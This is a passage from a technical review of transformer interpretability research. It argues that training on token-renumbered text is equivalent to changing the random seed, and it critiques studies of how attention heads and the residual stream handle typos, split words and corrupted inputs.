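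For a full model, let $E$ be the embedding table, with row $E_t$ for token $t$, and let $\theta$ stand for all the other weights, including every attention head. GPT-2 also uses $E$ as its unembedding. Let $\pi$ be the secret renumbering and $E^\pi$ the table with its rows moved to match, so that $E^\pi_{\pi(t)} = E_t$. On coded text, a model with the moved table computes the same vectors in every layer as the original does on plain text. It also gives each token the same score, listed under a new number. The training loss $L$, which depends on the probability of the right next token, is therefore the same:

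$$L(E^\pi, \theta;\ \pi(x)) = L(E, \theta;\ x) .$$

Since the losses are equal, so are the gradients. Row $\pi(t)$ of the moved table gets the gradient that row $t$ gets in the plain run, and the gradients for $\theta$ are identical. AdamW, the training algorithm that Florencio and Barton used, updates each weight from that weight's own value and gradient history. They also limited the overall size of the gradient, which does not change when rows trade places. So if a coded run starts from $(E_0^\pi, \theta_0)$ and a plain run from $(E_0, \theta_0)$, and both read the same text in the same order, then after any number of steps $k$

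$$(E'_k, \theta'_k) = (E_k^\pi, \theta_k) ,$$

where the prime marks the coded run. All the attention heads in the two models are identical, weight for weight.

A training run on coded text draws its own random embedding table instead of starting from a reordered copy. But the starting embeddings of all tokens come from the same distribution, so reordering a table's rows doesn't change how likely it is to be drawn. Training on coded text can therefore produce the same models as training on plain text, with the same probabilities, apart from the order of the rows. Coding the text has the same effect on a training run as changing its random seed.

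Similar arguments are well known in learning theory. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) argues that reordering the inputs to a simple fully connected network leads to the same solution in another basis, as long as the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) notes that this also holds for Adam and small-batch training. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves a version for two-layer networks that learn modular addition.

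*Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) gives the most general statement. If a reordering leaves the distribution of starting weights unchanged, and training treats reordered weights the same way, then the reordering also leaves the distribution of trained weights unchanged. Adam meets the training condition if its running averages start at zero, interchangeable weights have the same settings, and neither the loss nor the stopping rule depends on the order. The paper mainly concerns reordering hidden units, but its argument covers any symmetry that training preserves, and the steps above show that token renumbering is one.

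The result is exact only with perfect arithmetic. Computers round, so adding numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums, and the differences may grow over a long run. But rounding doesn't inherently favor late heads over early ones. The argument would fail if the embeddings came from an already trained model, or if some of the software still used the old token numbers, for instance for the marker that ends a document. In the second case, the models could differ because of a programming error.

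### What a fixed code preserves

Florencio and Barton write that the code is functionally equivalent to the original once the embedding and output layers are reordered to match. A model trained from scratch learns the matching table along with everything else, so it has no old order to correct.

This also undermines their explanation. Two tokens have the same coded number exactly when they had the same plain number, so the second "John" is still a repeat of the first, and duplicate-token heads get the same information about repeats as before. The code hides the name from a human reader, but the new model never learned the old numbering, so it doesn't need to decipher the code.

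Such a fixed permutation also preserves token frequencies. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes the permuted text as a substitution cipher, which an attacker can try to break by matching common coded tokens with common words. A language model learns from the same patterns that leave the cipher open to attack.

Earlier research on multilingual models relied on this. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) used "Fake-English", English in different characters, which kept the structure of English but shared no vocabulary with it. What models learned from Fake-English transferred to Spanish, Hindi and Russian almost as well as what they learned from real English. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) made its own version by adding 2,048 to every token number, which is even closer to token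 re-encoding. Neither paper examined which heads did the work.

The same reasoning applies to the kind of task that Florencio and Barton chose. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) define a class of tasks, including IOI, in which the answer depends on how tokens in the prompt relate to each other. A model that completes "a b … a" with "b" can use the same mechanism to complete "u v … u" with "v". They require this relabelling of tokens to preserve any fixed associations that the task relies on. Retraining on coded text meets this condition because the code renumbers both sides of every association.

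### How much heads differ between training runs

A coded and a plain model may still have different heads, but they should differ about as much as two plain models trained from different seeds. Musat and colleagues found that in small attention-only transformers, the random starting weights determined which of several possible circuits developed. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, so slightly different starting weights could lead to a different circuit.

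Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured such differences most directly in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 types of GPT-like model with two to twelve layers, varying the number of heads, the presence of MLPs and the training algorithm. They trained 50 models of each smaller type, differing only in random seed, and five of each of the two types with GPT-2 small's design, for a total of 1,210 models.

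Since head numbers do not correspond between runs, they looked for each head's closest counterpart. Let $A_h(p)$ be the table of attention weights that head $h$ produces on prompt $p$. For a head $h$ in one run, its similarity to another run $n$ is

$$s_n(h) = \max_{h'} \ \frac{1}{100} \sum_{p=1}^{100} \cos\big(A_h(p),\, A_{h'}(p)\big) ,$$

where $h'$ ranges over the heads in the same layer of run $n$, and $\cos$ is 1 when two tables have the same pattern. The average of $s_n(h)$ over all the other runs is the head's stability.

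The middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose in the last layers. In models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was roughly 40% to 80% of the way through. In a twelve-layer model, that range covers about layers 4 to 8 in the IOI circuit's numbering, where GPT-2 small has its induction and S-inhibition heads.

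A stability of 0.70 is weaker evidence of similar attention than it seems, because attention weights are never negative and two unrelated heads can still score well above zero. For example, suppose two heads both give 90% of their attention to the first word of a sentence, but one gives the remaining 10% to "Mary" and the other gives it to "John". Their similarity at that position is $0.81/0.82$, or about 0.99, even though the remaining 10% could decide the answer in IOI.

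Bali and colleagues also let heads match across layers. Most heads still matched best with a head in the same layer, but middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers. The same function can therefore appear a layer earlier or later from one seed to the next, and an experimenter with only two models could easily mistake this difference for a shift of work between layers.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues measured its similarity differently, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. This result resembles a pattern in which information follows the same overall path while the roles of individual heads change. Florencio and Barton attribute that pattern to their code, but Bali and colleagues used no code.

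Training with AdamW instead of plain Adam made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and hardly changed the models' accuracy in predicting text. Longer prompts lowered stability, most of all in the middle layers. Unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions in later layers than in early ones, although the correlations were small and noisy.

Trott found a similar mix of regularity and variation in Pythia models when he tracked heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after about 1,000 training steps (two billion tokens), but their positions in the network varied more.

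These experiments make ordinary variation between seeds a likely explanation for Florencio and Barton's results, but they don't show that the variation is large enough to produce them. Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns on general prompts and did not patch any heads on IOI. *Same behavior, different mechanism* provides the closest evidence on that task, where GPT-2-small models from different seeds needed different numbers of heads. Florencio and Barton's models also differed in their training text, which could add to the variation.

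### Encodings that do impose a cost

Other changes do make the text harder for a model to use. Some destroy information, some keep all of it but in a form the architecture handles badly, and some put the text in a code the trained model has never seen.

*Mission* (2024) trained GPT-2 models on "impossible" languages made by altering English. The models learned shuffled word order better when the shuffle followed a fixed, reversible rule than when it was random. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-2's perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. Compared with a model trained on ordinary text, perplexity was 58% higher with a fixed shuffle and 84% higher with a random one.

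An encoding can be reversible and still do harm. The fixed shuffle loses no information, but unlike renumbering tokens, which leaves each token in its place, it separates words that belong together and changes which words the model has already seen when it predicts the next one.

Even renumbering the tokens greatly harms the performance of a model whose weights stay fixed. Kim and Kang (2026), in *AlienLM*, gave trained models text in which they had swapped each token for another by a fixed one-to-one rule. Training had given each embedding the meaning of its token, so the embeddings were no longer interchangeable random vectors. Llama 3 8B's average score on seven benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 24.8%, and its score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 75.9% to 1.2%.

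| Encoding | Reversible | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word shuffle | yes | GPT-2 trained on it | perplexity 58% higher |
| Random word shuffle | no | GPT-2 trained on it | perplexity 84% higher |
| One-to-one token swap | yes | Llama 3 8B, no retraining | 24.8% average score |
| Random one-to-one token swap | yes | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on it | 37.0% average score |
| Token swap chosen to pair similar tokens | yes | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on it | 52.9% average score |

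Fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss, though it recovered more when Kim and Kang paired tokens with similar embeddings. Florencio and Barton's explanation would make more sense for a fine-tuned model than for their own, which they trained from scratch. The early layers of a fine-tuned model were fitted to the old tokens, so later layers might well have to correct for that.

A model with fixed weights can also learn a little of a code from examples in its prompt. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the words in each example, either with the same substitute every time or with a new random word each time. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether product reviews were positive with 72.3% accuracy under the consistent code and 64.7% under the random one. With 50 examples, the figures were 82.6% and 72.5%. The researchers also examined the model's intermediate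 predictions at each layer. As a consistent substitute recurred, the deeper layers came to rank it above the original word, which did not happen with random substitutes. This is some evidence that late layers adapt to a code, but the analysis covers each layer's predictions and does not identify any heads.

### The experiment that would decide the matter

Florencio and Barton report no control model trained on the same text in the same way but with plain token numbers. Without one, we can't separate the effect of the code from the other differences between their two models. Even with such a control, they would have had only one run per condition. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) acknowledges that this limitation "precludes formal statistical inference" in its own GPT-2 experiments. In those experiments, the final training loss was more than twice as high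 for a reversed language as for natural language, whereas Jia and colleagues found that full reversal raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1.1%. The two set-ups differ in more than the seed, but the gap is a reason not to rely on one comparison.

A first check, which needs no training, is to reorder the rows of the released GPT-2 small's embedding table to match a random code and run the IOI prompts in that code. Every patching result should be the same as before, and any difference would mean the software has an error. A short training run could test the learning step in the same way. A plain model and a coded one would start from matching weights and read the same text in the same order, and their losses should agree up to rounding.

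In the main experiment, researchers would train five models on plain FineWeb-Edu tokens and five on coded ones. Each model would have its own seed, and each coded model would have its own code. Everything else would be the same, including dropout, the number of training steps and the order of the text. The researchers would then test the models on thousands of IOI prompts from many templates and report each model's accuracy and logit difference before any patching. They would identify heads by what they do rather than by their numbers.

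They would also choose one measure of the shift in advance, such as the share of the total patching effect that comes from layers 9 to 11. If the code had no effect, all 252 ways of splitting the ten models into five plain and five coded would be equally likely, so the probability that every coded model had a larger share than every plain one would be 1 in 252. With one model of each kind, as in the original comparison, the coded model would have the larger share half the time by chance.

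Many of the models needed for the baseline already exist. Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all their models, including five with GPT-2 small's design that they trained with AdamW on nine billion tokens of plain text, close to the ten billion that Florencio and Barton used. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia. Patching the five GPT-2-type models on IOI would show how much the balance between early and late heads varies without any code. If they differ as much as Florencio and Barton's two models do, the code would not be needed to explain the difference between those two.

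## What heads do when a fixed model reads misspelled or corrupted text

Misspelled text is harder for a model with fixed weights than re-encoded tokens are for a model trained on them from scratch. The fixed model's embedding table and early layers fit correct spelling, while the model trained from scratch learns the code as its vocabulary and has nothing to repair. A typo also differs from deleting a head, because it corrupts the text before any head processes it.

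### Why a typo is hard

Tokenizers keep most common words whole and cut other strings into pieces. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025), "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". Instead of the vector it learned for "young", the model receives two others that have little to do with youth.

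Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered one word in ten in prompts for several models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when they replaced letters with neighbours on the keyboard, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent letters. Adding fillers such as "um" lengthened the prompts but left accuracy at 84.0%. Keyboard errors also lowered the average accuracy of GPT-5.4, a larger model, on four benchmarks, from 90.8% to 81.5% with its reasoning mode off and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking-nano dropped from 91.3% to 86.5% on a general-knowledge test when 5% of words had a typo, although most of its reasoning traces suggest that it detected the errors.

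Some of these errors come from corruptions that no head could undo, because they change a quantity and so do not really preserve the label. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, gives 84, which is a valid number but makes it a different problem. Of the GSM8K problems that the models had solved in clean form, they got 77% wrong when a swap hit a numeral and 33% wrong when it did not.

Misspellings also seem to hurt models more than unfamiliar token boundaries do. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the spelling and changed only where the tokenizer split each word. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.0% to 70.3%. It fell further, from 69.8% to 42.0%, when Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in a tenth of the words. The two groups used different prompts, so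 the comparison is rough.

It also matters how familiar the pieces of a split word are. Llama-3.3-70B scored 95% on a sample of clean GSM8K problems, 91% when Zhu and colleagues added character confusions typical of scanned text, and 79% when they swapped letters. The scanning errors split more words than the swaps did, but into more familiar pieces.

### Joining the pieces into a word

Early layers have to combine the pieces of a broken word before later layers can use the word, a step researchers call detokenization. Since a head reads only the current and earlier positions, the last piece is the first position where it can combine all of them.

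Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama2-7B recovers a whole word from its pieces. At each layer, they found the vector in the embedding table closest to the residual stream at the last piece. For correctly spelled words that they had cut into pieces, the closest vector belonged to the original word in over 80% of cases at the best layer, around layer 15. For words with added typos, the figure was about 40%, peaking at about the same depth. The model apparently processes a typo much as it processes any broken word, but recovers the original word less often. In layers 1 and 2, the last piece of a multi-token word attended more to the preceding pieces than a whole word attended to the tokens before it. In later layers it attended to them less.

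Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the step to particular heads, again using Llama2-7B and correctly spelled words. They paired words that share a last piece, such as "poor" ("po" + "or"), which the model joins successfully, and "error" ("err" + "or"), which it mostly fails to join. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between the two runs, measured by how closely the state near the end of the network matched the whole word "poor".

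Three heads accounted for most of this effect. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and patching all three closed 39%. The joint effect is larger than the 24% sum of the separate effects, so these heads complement each other. If they could replace one another, the joint effect would be smaller than the sum, because patching one head would already provide some of what patching the others adds.

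The heads carry only a weak signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece at the current position. Busigin and Pinter showed this with pairs of words that share a first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". The attention outputs were nearly the same in both runs, and patching them closed 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP closed 53%.

Longer words show some redundancy between token positions. In a word split into five tokens, the middle ones pass information to the last. Corrupting all the middle positions at once did 1.6 times as much damage as the separate corruptions added together, so when only one is corrupted, the intact ones partly compensate.

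Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, though the steps took more layers in models that, like GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each absolute position. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar head in Pythia 2.8B (layer 2, head 5) that moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its end. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds that the attention weights themselves favor related and nearby tokens.

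Heads like these are active on ordinary text because rare words and names are split into several tokens. A model can therefore make some sense of a typo without using heads that are normally inactive. Experiments that split words artificially cannot show whether these heads also work differently on typos.

### Attention to damaged words

In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words and gave them to Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the hidden state at the scrambled word's last token with that of the intact word. The two were almost the same by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but their cosine similarity reached only about 0.5 when all of them were.

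Wang, Gu and colleagues then measured how strongly the word's last piece attended to all of the word's pieces, including itself. In the 1B model, heads 14, 24 and 25 of the final layer attended strongly to the word whether or not it was scrambled. Heads 2 and 3 of the first layer did so only when it was scrambled. As the scrambling increased, total attention to the word rose in every layer, and more heads attended strongly to it. They conclude that the models have heads specialised for word form.

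But the measure adds up attention over all of a word's pieces, and the intact words were single tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens gives a one-token word 5%. If scrambling splits that word into four pieces, the text has 23 tokens and the head gives the word 17%, though it still spreads its attention evenly. Some of the rise must come from this splitting. Wang, Gu and colleagues also didn't remove any heads, so they don't show that the attention helps.

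Removing the surrounding words hardly changed how well the models recovered a scrambled word. That is surprising, because context is sometimes the only clue. Scrambling the inner letters of "form", for example, can produce "from". *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) found that BERT does use context to tell such words apart. BERT reads in both directions, whereas a Llama model has seen only the preceding text when it reaches the end of a word. The Llama model may still use context at later positions, but Wang, Gu and colleagues did not measure this.

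Zhu and colleagues intervened on the attention instead of only measuring it. They, too, found that misspelled pieces draw a lot of attention, mostly in the middle and final layers, and they first took this for a distraction. Yet weakening the attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy, by as much as 31 percentage points on GSM8K. They then ran the misspelled prompts with the attention pattern of the clean run, the embeddings of the clean run, or both. The table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each change recovered:

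| Restored from the clean run | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Embeddings | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Each figure is based on 100 problems, and Qwen's figures are especially unreliable because it had lost little accuracy in the first place. Even so, clean attention alone made performance worse in all four models, significantly so in three. A typo changes both where a head attends and what it copies from there. If the word's meaning is spread across its pieces in an unusual way, a head has to attend to unusual positions to collect it, and forcing the head to attend as if the word were intact prevents that.

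### Typo neurons and typo heads

Tsuji and colleagues made the most direct search for specialised heads. They tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a dictionary definition from WordNet, such as "a young swan", and had to name the word, "cygnet". For each model, they kept 5,000 definitions (1,000 for Llama) that it already answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important token. After one such typo, accuracy was 86% for the smallest Gemma model and 95% for the largest.

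A typo also changes how many tokens a word has, so the experiment included a third, "split" version of each prompt. The spelling was correct, but the tokenizer cut the text into as many tokens as the misspelled version, for example "y" and "oung" for "young". A component that responds only to the extra tokens should also respond to this version.

For heads, the measure was how widely attention spreads. If a head's attention over $m$ tokens is $P$, and $U$ is perfectly even attention over them, the score is

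$$s = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)}{\log_2 m},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $P$ is from $U$. The score is 0 for even attention and 1 when all the attention goes to one token. Attention of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% over four tokens scores 0.32, while 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% scores 0.04. Tsuji and colleagues combined the scores over all positions and prompts, and rated each head by

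$$\Delta_h = s_{\text{typo}} - \max(s_{\text{clean}},\, s_{\text{split}}).$$

Tsuji and colleagues labeled the 1.5% of heads with the largest $\Delta_h$ in either direction "typo heads". The strongest negative values were about ten times the size of the strongest positive ones, and they conclude that heads fix typos by attending broadly to the context.

The formula is biased towards that conclusion. $\Delta_h$ is positive only if the typo score exceeds both of the others, but it is negative whenever the typo score is below the larger of them. If a head scores 0.50 on clean text, 0.52 on split text and 0.51 on text with a typo, its $\Delta_h$ is $-0.01$, even though the typo had no unusual effect. This bias alone could explain the average $\Delta_h$, which is between $-0.003$ and $-0.005$ in every model, but it less easily explains the few heads with extreme values.

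The depth of these heads varies by model family. Gemma 2 has some in the first tenth of its layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have almost none there. In larger models, more of the heads show no particular response. For neurons, Tsuji and colleagues compared activation strength instead of attention and selected the top 0.5%. These "typo neurons" were common in the early layers of Gemma and the late layers of Llama and Qwen, and also appeared in good numbers in the middle layers of all three. In Gemma, more of them were active between 20% and 40% of the way through the network when the model handled the typo correctly than when it failed.

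Tsuji and colleagues then set the attention scores of the typo heads to zero. The table gives accuracy on clean prompts, followed by accuracy on prompts with one typo:

| Model | Intact | Random heads removed | Typo heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100%, 86% | 87%, 80% | 81%, 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100%, 93% | 80%, 76% | 89%, 81% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100%, 95% | 35%, 33% | 69%, 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100%, 92% | 97%, 88% | 46%, 41% |
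| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100%, 92% | 55%, 53% | 39%, 37% |

Removing the typo heads lowered accuracy on clean text about as much as on text with a typo, and considerably more in the smallest Gemma model, which suggests that these heads do more than fix typos. The models had answered the clean prompts correctly before the removal, so any disturbance was bound to lower clean accuracy, but it fell by as much as 61 points. In the Llama models and the two largest Qwen models, removing either set of heads left accuracy at 18% or less, so those results are not evidence about typos in particular.

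The random heads are also a poor baseline. Removing 22 of them from Gemma 2 27B did far more harm than removing its typo heads, probably because the random set happened to include something essential. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, and a single random draw can make any chosen set look important or unimportant by comparison.

The neurons come slightly closer to specialising in typos. Removing them from Qwen 2.5 14B lowered the score by 8 points on clean prompts and 13 on prompts with a typo, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. In Gemma 2 27B, though, removing them lowered the score by 4 points on both kinds of prompt.

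These results fit general-purpose heads better than specialised ones. They don't show that the general heads are working harder to fix the typo, because a typo can also change a head's response by disrupting it. Tsuji and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish components that fix typos from components that typos damage. Their example of a damaged component is head 11 of layer 2 in Gemma 2 9B, which normally recognises sentence boundaries. *At the Edge of Understanding* supports this caution. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break a model's internal state into separate features, and finds that typos activate extra features, most of them spurious.

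### Context restoration

Garg and Beck studied how a model still reaches the right answer when much of its input is damaged, and they attribute this to the residual stream rather than any particular head.

Part of Garg and Beck's evidence comes from two small transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs. One has four layers and the other has ten, with eight heads per layer. Garg and Beck trained both on undamaged number sequences with simple rules, such as adding the same amount each time, and tested them on sequences of 40 to 140 numbers. In the tests, they replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers with zeros, wrong numbers from within the sequence's range, or numbers from outside it. The models had to predict the next number of the original sequence. When zeros replaced 10% of the numbers, the ten-layer model was right 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67% at 30% corruption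 and 23% at 50%.

The remaining results come from five pretrained models: Gemma-3-1B, OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. They answered science questions, commonsense questions and questions about a short passage. Of the four kinds of corruption, deleting words and replacing words with function words did the most harm. Scrambling letters did less, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least. Performance fell most on questions about a passage, presumably because the passage held the facts needed to answer them.

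In the arithmetic task, the model can answer correctly without restoring the corrupted numbers. In "2, 4, 0, 8, 10", where the 0 replaced a 6, the 8 and 10 are enough to work out that the next number is 12. Garg and Beck never corrupted the last number, so at 10% corruption the last two are both intact about nine times in ten. A model that used only those two would do well on sequences with a constant step, so 95% accuracy is compatible with a mechanism that mostly ignores the corrupted numbers.

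### Why the patching effect moves to the last position

Garg and Beck traced the effects of corruption through the network by patching clean activations into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. They patched the corrupted positions separately from the others and recorded the absolute change in the correct answer's logit per position.

At layer 0 of the ten-layer model, patching the corrupted positions had about 20 times the effect of patching the others. By layers 3 and 4, patching the corrupted positions had almost no effect, and patching the others had more. In the late layers, nearly all the effect came from patching the last position, where the model gives its answer. Its effect was 17 times that of the other uncorrupted positions. The pretrained models showed the same shift, at a depth that varied with the task.

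Garg and Beck describe this as a two-phase process of repair, but much of it follows from how a transformer is built. In "2, 4, 0, 8, 10", only the third position differs from the clean run before the first layer, so patching that position there turns the corrupted run into the clean run, and patching any other position does nothing. After the last layer, the model reads its answer from the final position alone, so only patching that position can change the answer. The effect of patching therefore has to move from the third position to the final one whether the model recovers or fails. Experiments can only reveal the route it takes and the depth at which it moves.

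The same movement of information between positions happens when nothing needs repair. In the IOI task, for example, an undamaged GPT-2 small moves the decisive information to the final word. The heads at each layer do their usual work while the information passes from one position to the next. A shift in position with depth is therefore not a shift of work between heads, and it does not support the claim that late heads take over from early ones when tokens are re-encoded.

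Patching shows where a clean state can still undo the damage from corrupted text, but the model may not repair any damage itself at those layers. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep the two separate. The study collected prompts that a model answered correctly until typos or similar errors were added, then patched in the clean state of one layer at a time. In Phi-3.5, this rescued the most answers at layers 1 to 8. Prompts that the model still answered correctly despite the errors became distinguishable from those it got wrong at much later layers, most clearly at layers 28 to 32. Small trainable modules added to repair the damage also did the most harm on mathematics problems when placed at the early layers where patching had worked best.

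The patching results also cover few ordinary typos. Garg and Beck could compare positions only when the clean and corrupted prompts had the same number of tokens, so they left out pairs with different token counts. A misspelling typically splits one token into two or three, which changes the count unless another change offsets it.

### What separates recovery from failure

Garg and Beck next compared the residual stream at the last position between the clean and corrupted runs. In the ten-layer model, the cosine similarity stayed around 0.95 when the model recovered and fell to about 0.40 by the final layer when it failed. To check that the similarity did not merely reflect how much of the input was damaged, they tested it separately at each corruption rate, where it distinguished recoveries from failures with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance).

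At the final layer, the similarity between the perturbed and clean states is close to a restatement of the result, because the model computes its answer from that state. Similarity at earlier layers is more informative. In the pretrained models, similarity was a weaker guide to success, especially for scrambled letters and irrelevant sentences, where successes and failures often remained equally close to the clean run. A linear probe, which learns a weighted sum of all the entries in the state, predicted success better. The difference between success and failure therefore lies partly in directions that have little effect on the overall similarity.

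Corruption can also be detectable in a model's activations even when the model doesn't recover from it. Another probe could tell corrupted from clean prompts almost perfectly from the earliest layers of the pretrained models, including prompts that the model went on to get wrong. In the ten-layer arithmetic model, it detected zeros with an AUC of 0.98 at layer 0. Wrong numbers from within the sequence's range were harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.60 at layer 0 and 0.84 at layer 6. Such numbers can be identified as wrong only by comparing them with their neighbours, which evidently takes the model several layers.

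A further test asks how smoothly the output responds to the damage. Let $h$ be the clean state at the last position of some layer, $e$ the difference that the corruption makes to it, and $g$ the logit that the rest of the network computes from that state. Garg and Beck moved the clean state a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the corrupted one and compared the true change in the logit with a straight-line prediction from its gradient:

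$$r(\alpha) = \big|\, g(h + \alpha e) - g(h) - \alpha\, \nabla g(h) \cdot e \,\big| \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 \,\big| e^{\top} H e \big| ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply $g$ curves. For a quarter of the way, the prediction was good for successes and failures alike. For the whole way, the error was much larger for failures, by a factor of up to eight in the arithmetic models.

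They argue that failures encounter stronger curvature, and that a longer displacement alone cannot explain the result, because in the pretrained models the ratio between the two groups' errors grew from about 2 to about 4 as $\alpha$ increased. The formula doesn't support this conclusion. Suppose a failed example has an error of $0.8\alpha^2$ and a recovered one $0.4\alpha^2$. Their errors are 0.05 and 0.025 at $\alpha = 0.25$, and 0.8 and 0.4 at $\alpha = 1$, so the ratio stays at 2. A growing ratio means that terms beyond the second order matter, and those could become important just because the failed states lie further from the clean ones. Failures also tend to be the cases in which the logit fell a long way, so a large error at the full step is partly a result of which examples count as failures.

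### Predicting failure and training against it

The probes can help predict failures regardless of how one interprets the geometry. A deployed system has no clean prompt to compare with the corrupted one, so Garg and Beck trained a linear probe on the corrupted prompt alone, using the state at its last position after the first layer. The probe predicted model failures with a mean AUC of 0.78, and early layers after the first added little. The tenth of prompts it rated riskiest contained, on average, 2.6 times as many failures as a random tenth would have, and between 58% and 77% of those prompts failed.

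This figure pools all the corruption rates, however, and heavily damaged prompts fail more often. The probe may succeed partly by estimating the amount of damage, which is useful in deployment but less informative about repair. Busigin and Pinter avoid this problem to some extent, because every word in their comparison was cut into two correctly spelled pieces. From layer 2 of Llama2-7B, they could predict with an AUC of 0.94 whether the model would join the pieces successfully, although they compared only the best and worst fifths of the words. At least for split words, much of the outcome is settled within the first few layers.

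Training on damaged text helps a model handle it. Garg and Beck trained the ten-layer model further on sequences in which half the numbers were zeros. Before this training, its accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. Afterwards, it fell that far only when 90% were corrupted. Accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed, from 99.9% to 99.7%. Heavier corruption in training was less useful, with clean accuracy falling to 92.2% when 70% of the numbers were zeroed and to 60.0% when 90% were.

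The best-trained version also responded more linearly to a displacement of a given size, though Garg and Beck did not test whether this caused the improvement. Llama-3-8B improved with similar training, mostly on questions about a passage, but no single level of corruption was best for all tasks. Garg and Beck did not examine which heads had changed in either model.

### Does recovery depend on particular heads?

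The evidence that it doesn't comes from one experiment on the ten-layer arithmetic model. Garg and Beck chose a layer, picked four, six or all eight of its heads, and made them attend equally to every position up to the current one. They did this for each layer in turn and averaged the results. Accuracy on sequences with zeros was:

| Heads changed in one layer | 10% corrupted | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted |
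|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 67.0% | 22.6% |
| 4 of 8 | 95.0% | 68.3% | 18.9% |
| 6 of 8 | 93.9% | 65.3% | 20.0% |
| All 8 | 95.3% | 65.0% | 22.5% |

At 10% corruption, no layer's choice of where to attend can be indispensable, because the average accuracy over ten layers is above 90%, which would be impossible if changing one layer had reduced accuracy to zero. The test is less sensitive at 30% corruption. The last row shows the average falling by 2 points, which could happen if changing a single layer lowered accuracy by 20 points.

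The intervention is also milder than removing the head, because a head that attends equally to every token still copies an average of their information, which later heads may be able to use.

A more serious limitation is that Garg and Beck changed only one layer at a time. If a head in layer 3 and another in layer 6 can each do the job alone, changing only one leaves accuracy intact, as in the earlier toy example. The results would look the same whether the network had many backups, which self-repair after ablation makes a real possibility, or the model ignored the zeros and no single layer mattered much for continuing a sequence. Garg and Beck did not repeat the experiment on the pretrained models, where the known word-joining heads would have been obvious ones to test.

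In a model without MLPs, only the embeddings and the heads write to the residual stream, and only heads can move information between positions. Whatever accumulates at the last position, apart from the last token's embedding, got there through some head, so the residual stream isn't really an alternative to the heads. The experiment is good evidence that no single head or layer is essential in this small model, but it leaves open whether many heads share the work on every run or some take it over when others receive bad input.

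Changing heads in several layers at once, on both clean and corrupted sequences, would help to distinguish these possibilities. If removing the heads in either of two layers did no harm but removing both did, that would suggest backup. If removing both hurt performance much more on corrupted sequences than on clean ones, these heads would matter for recovery in particular, not just for arithmetic.

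## Whether the same circuit survives a change of prompt

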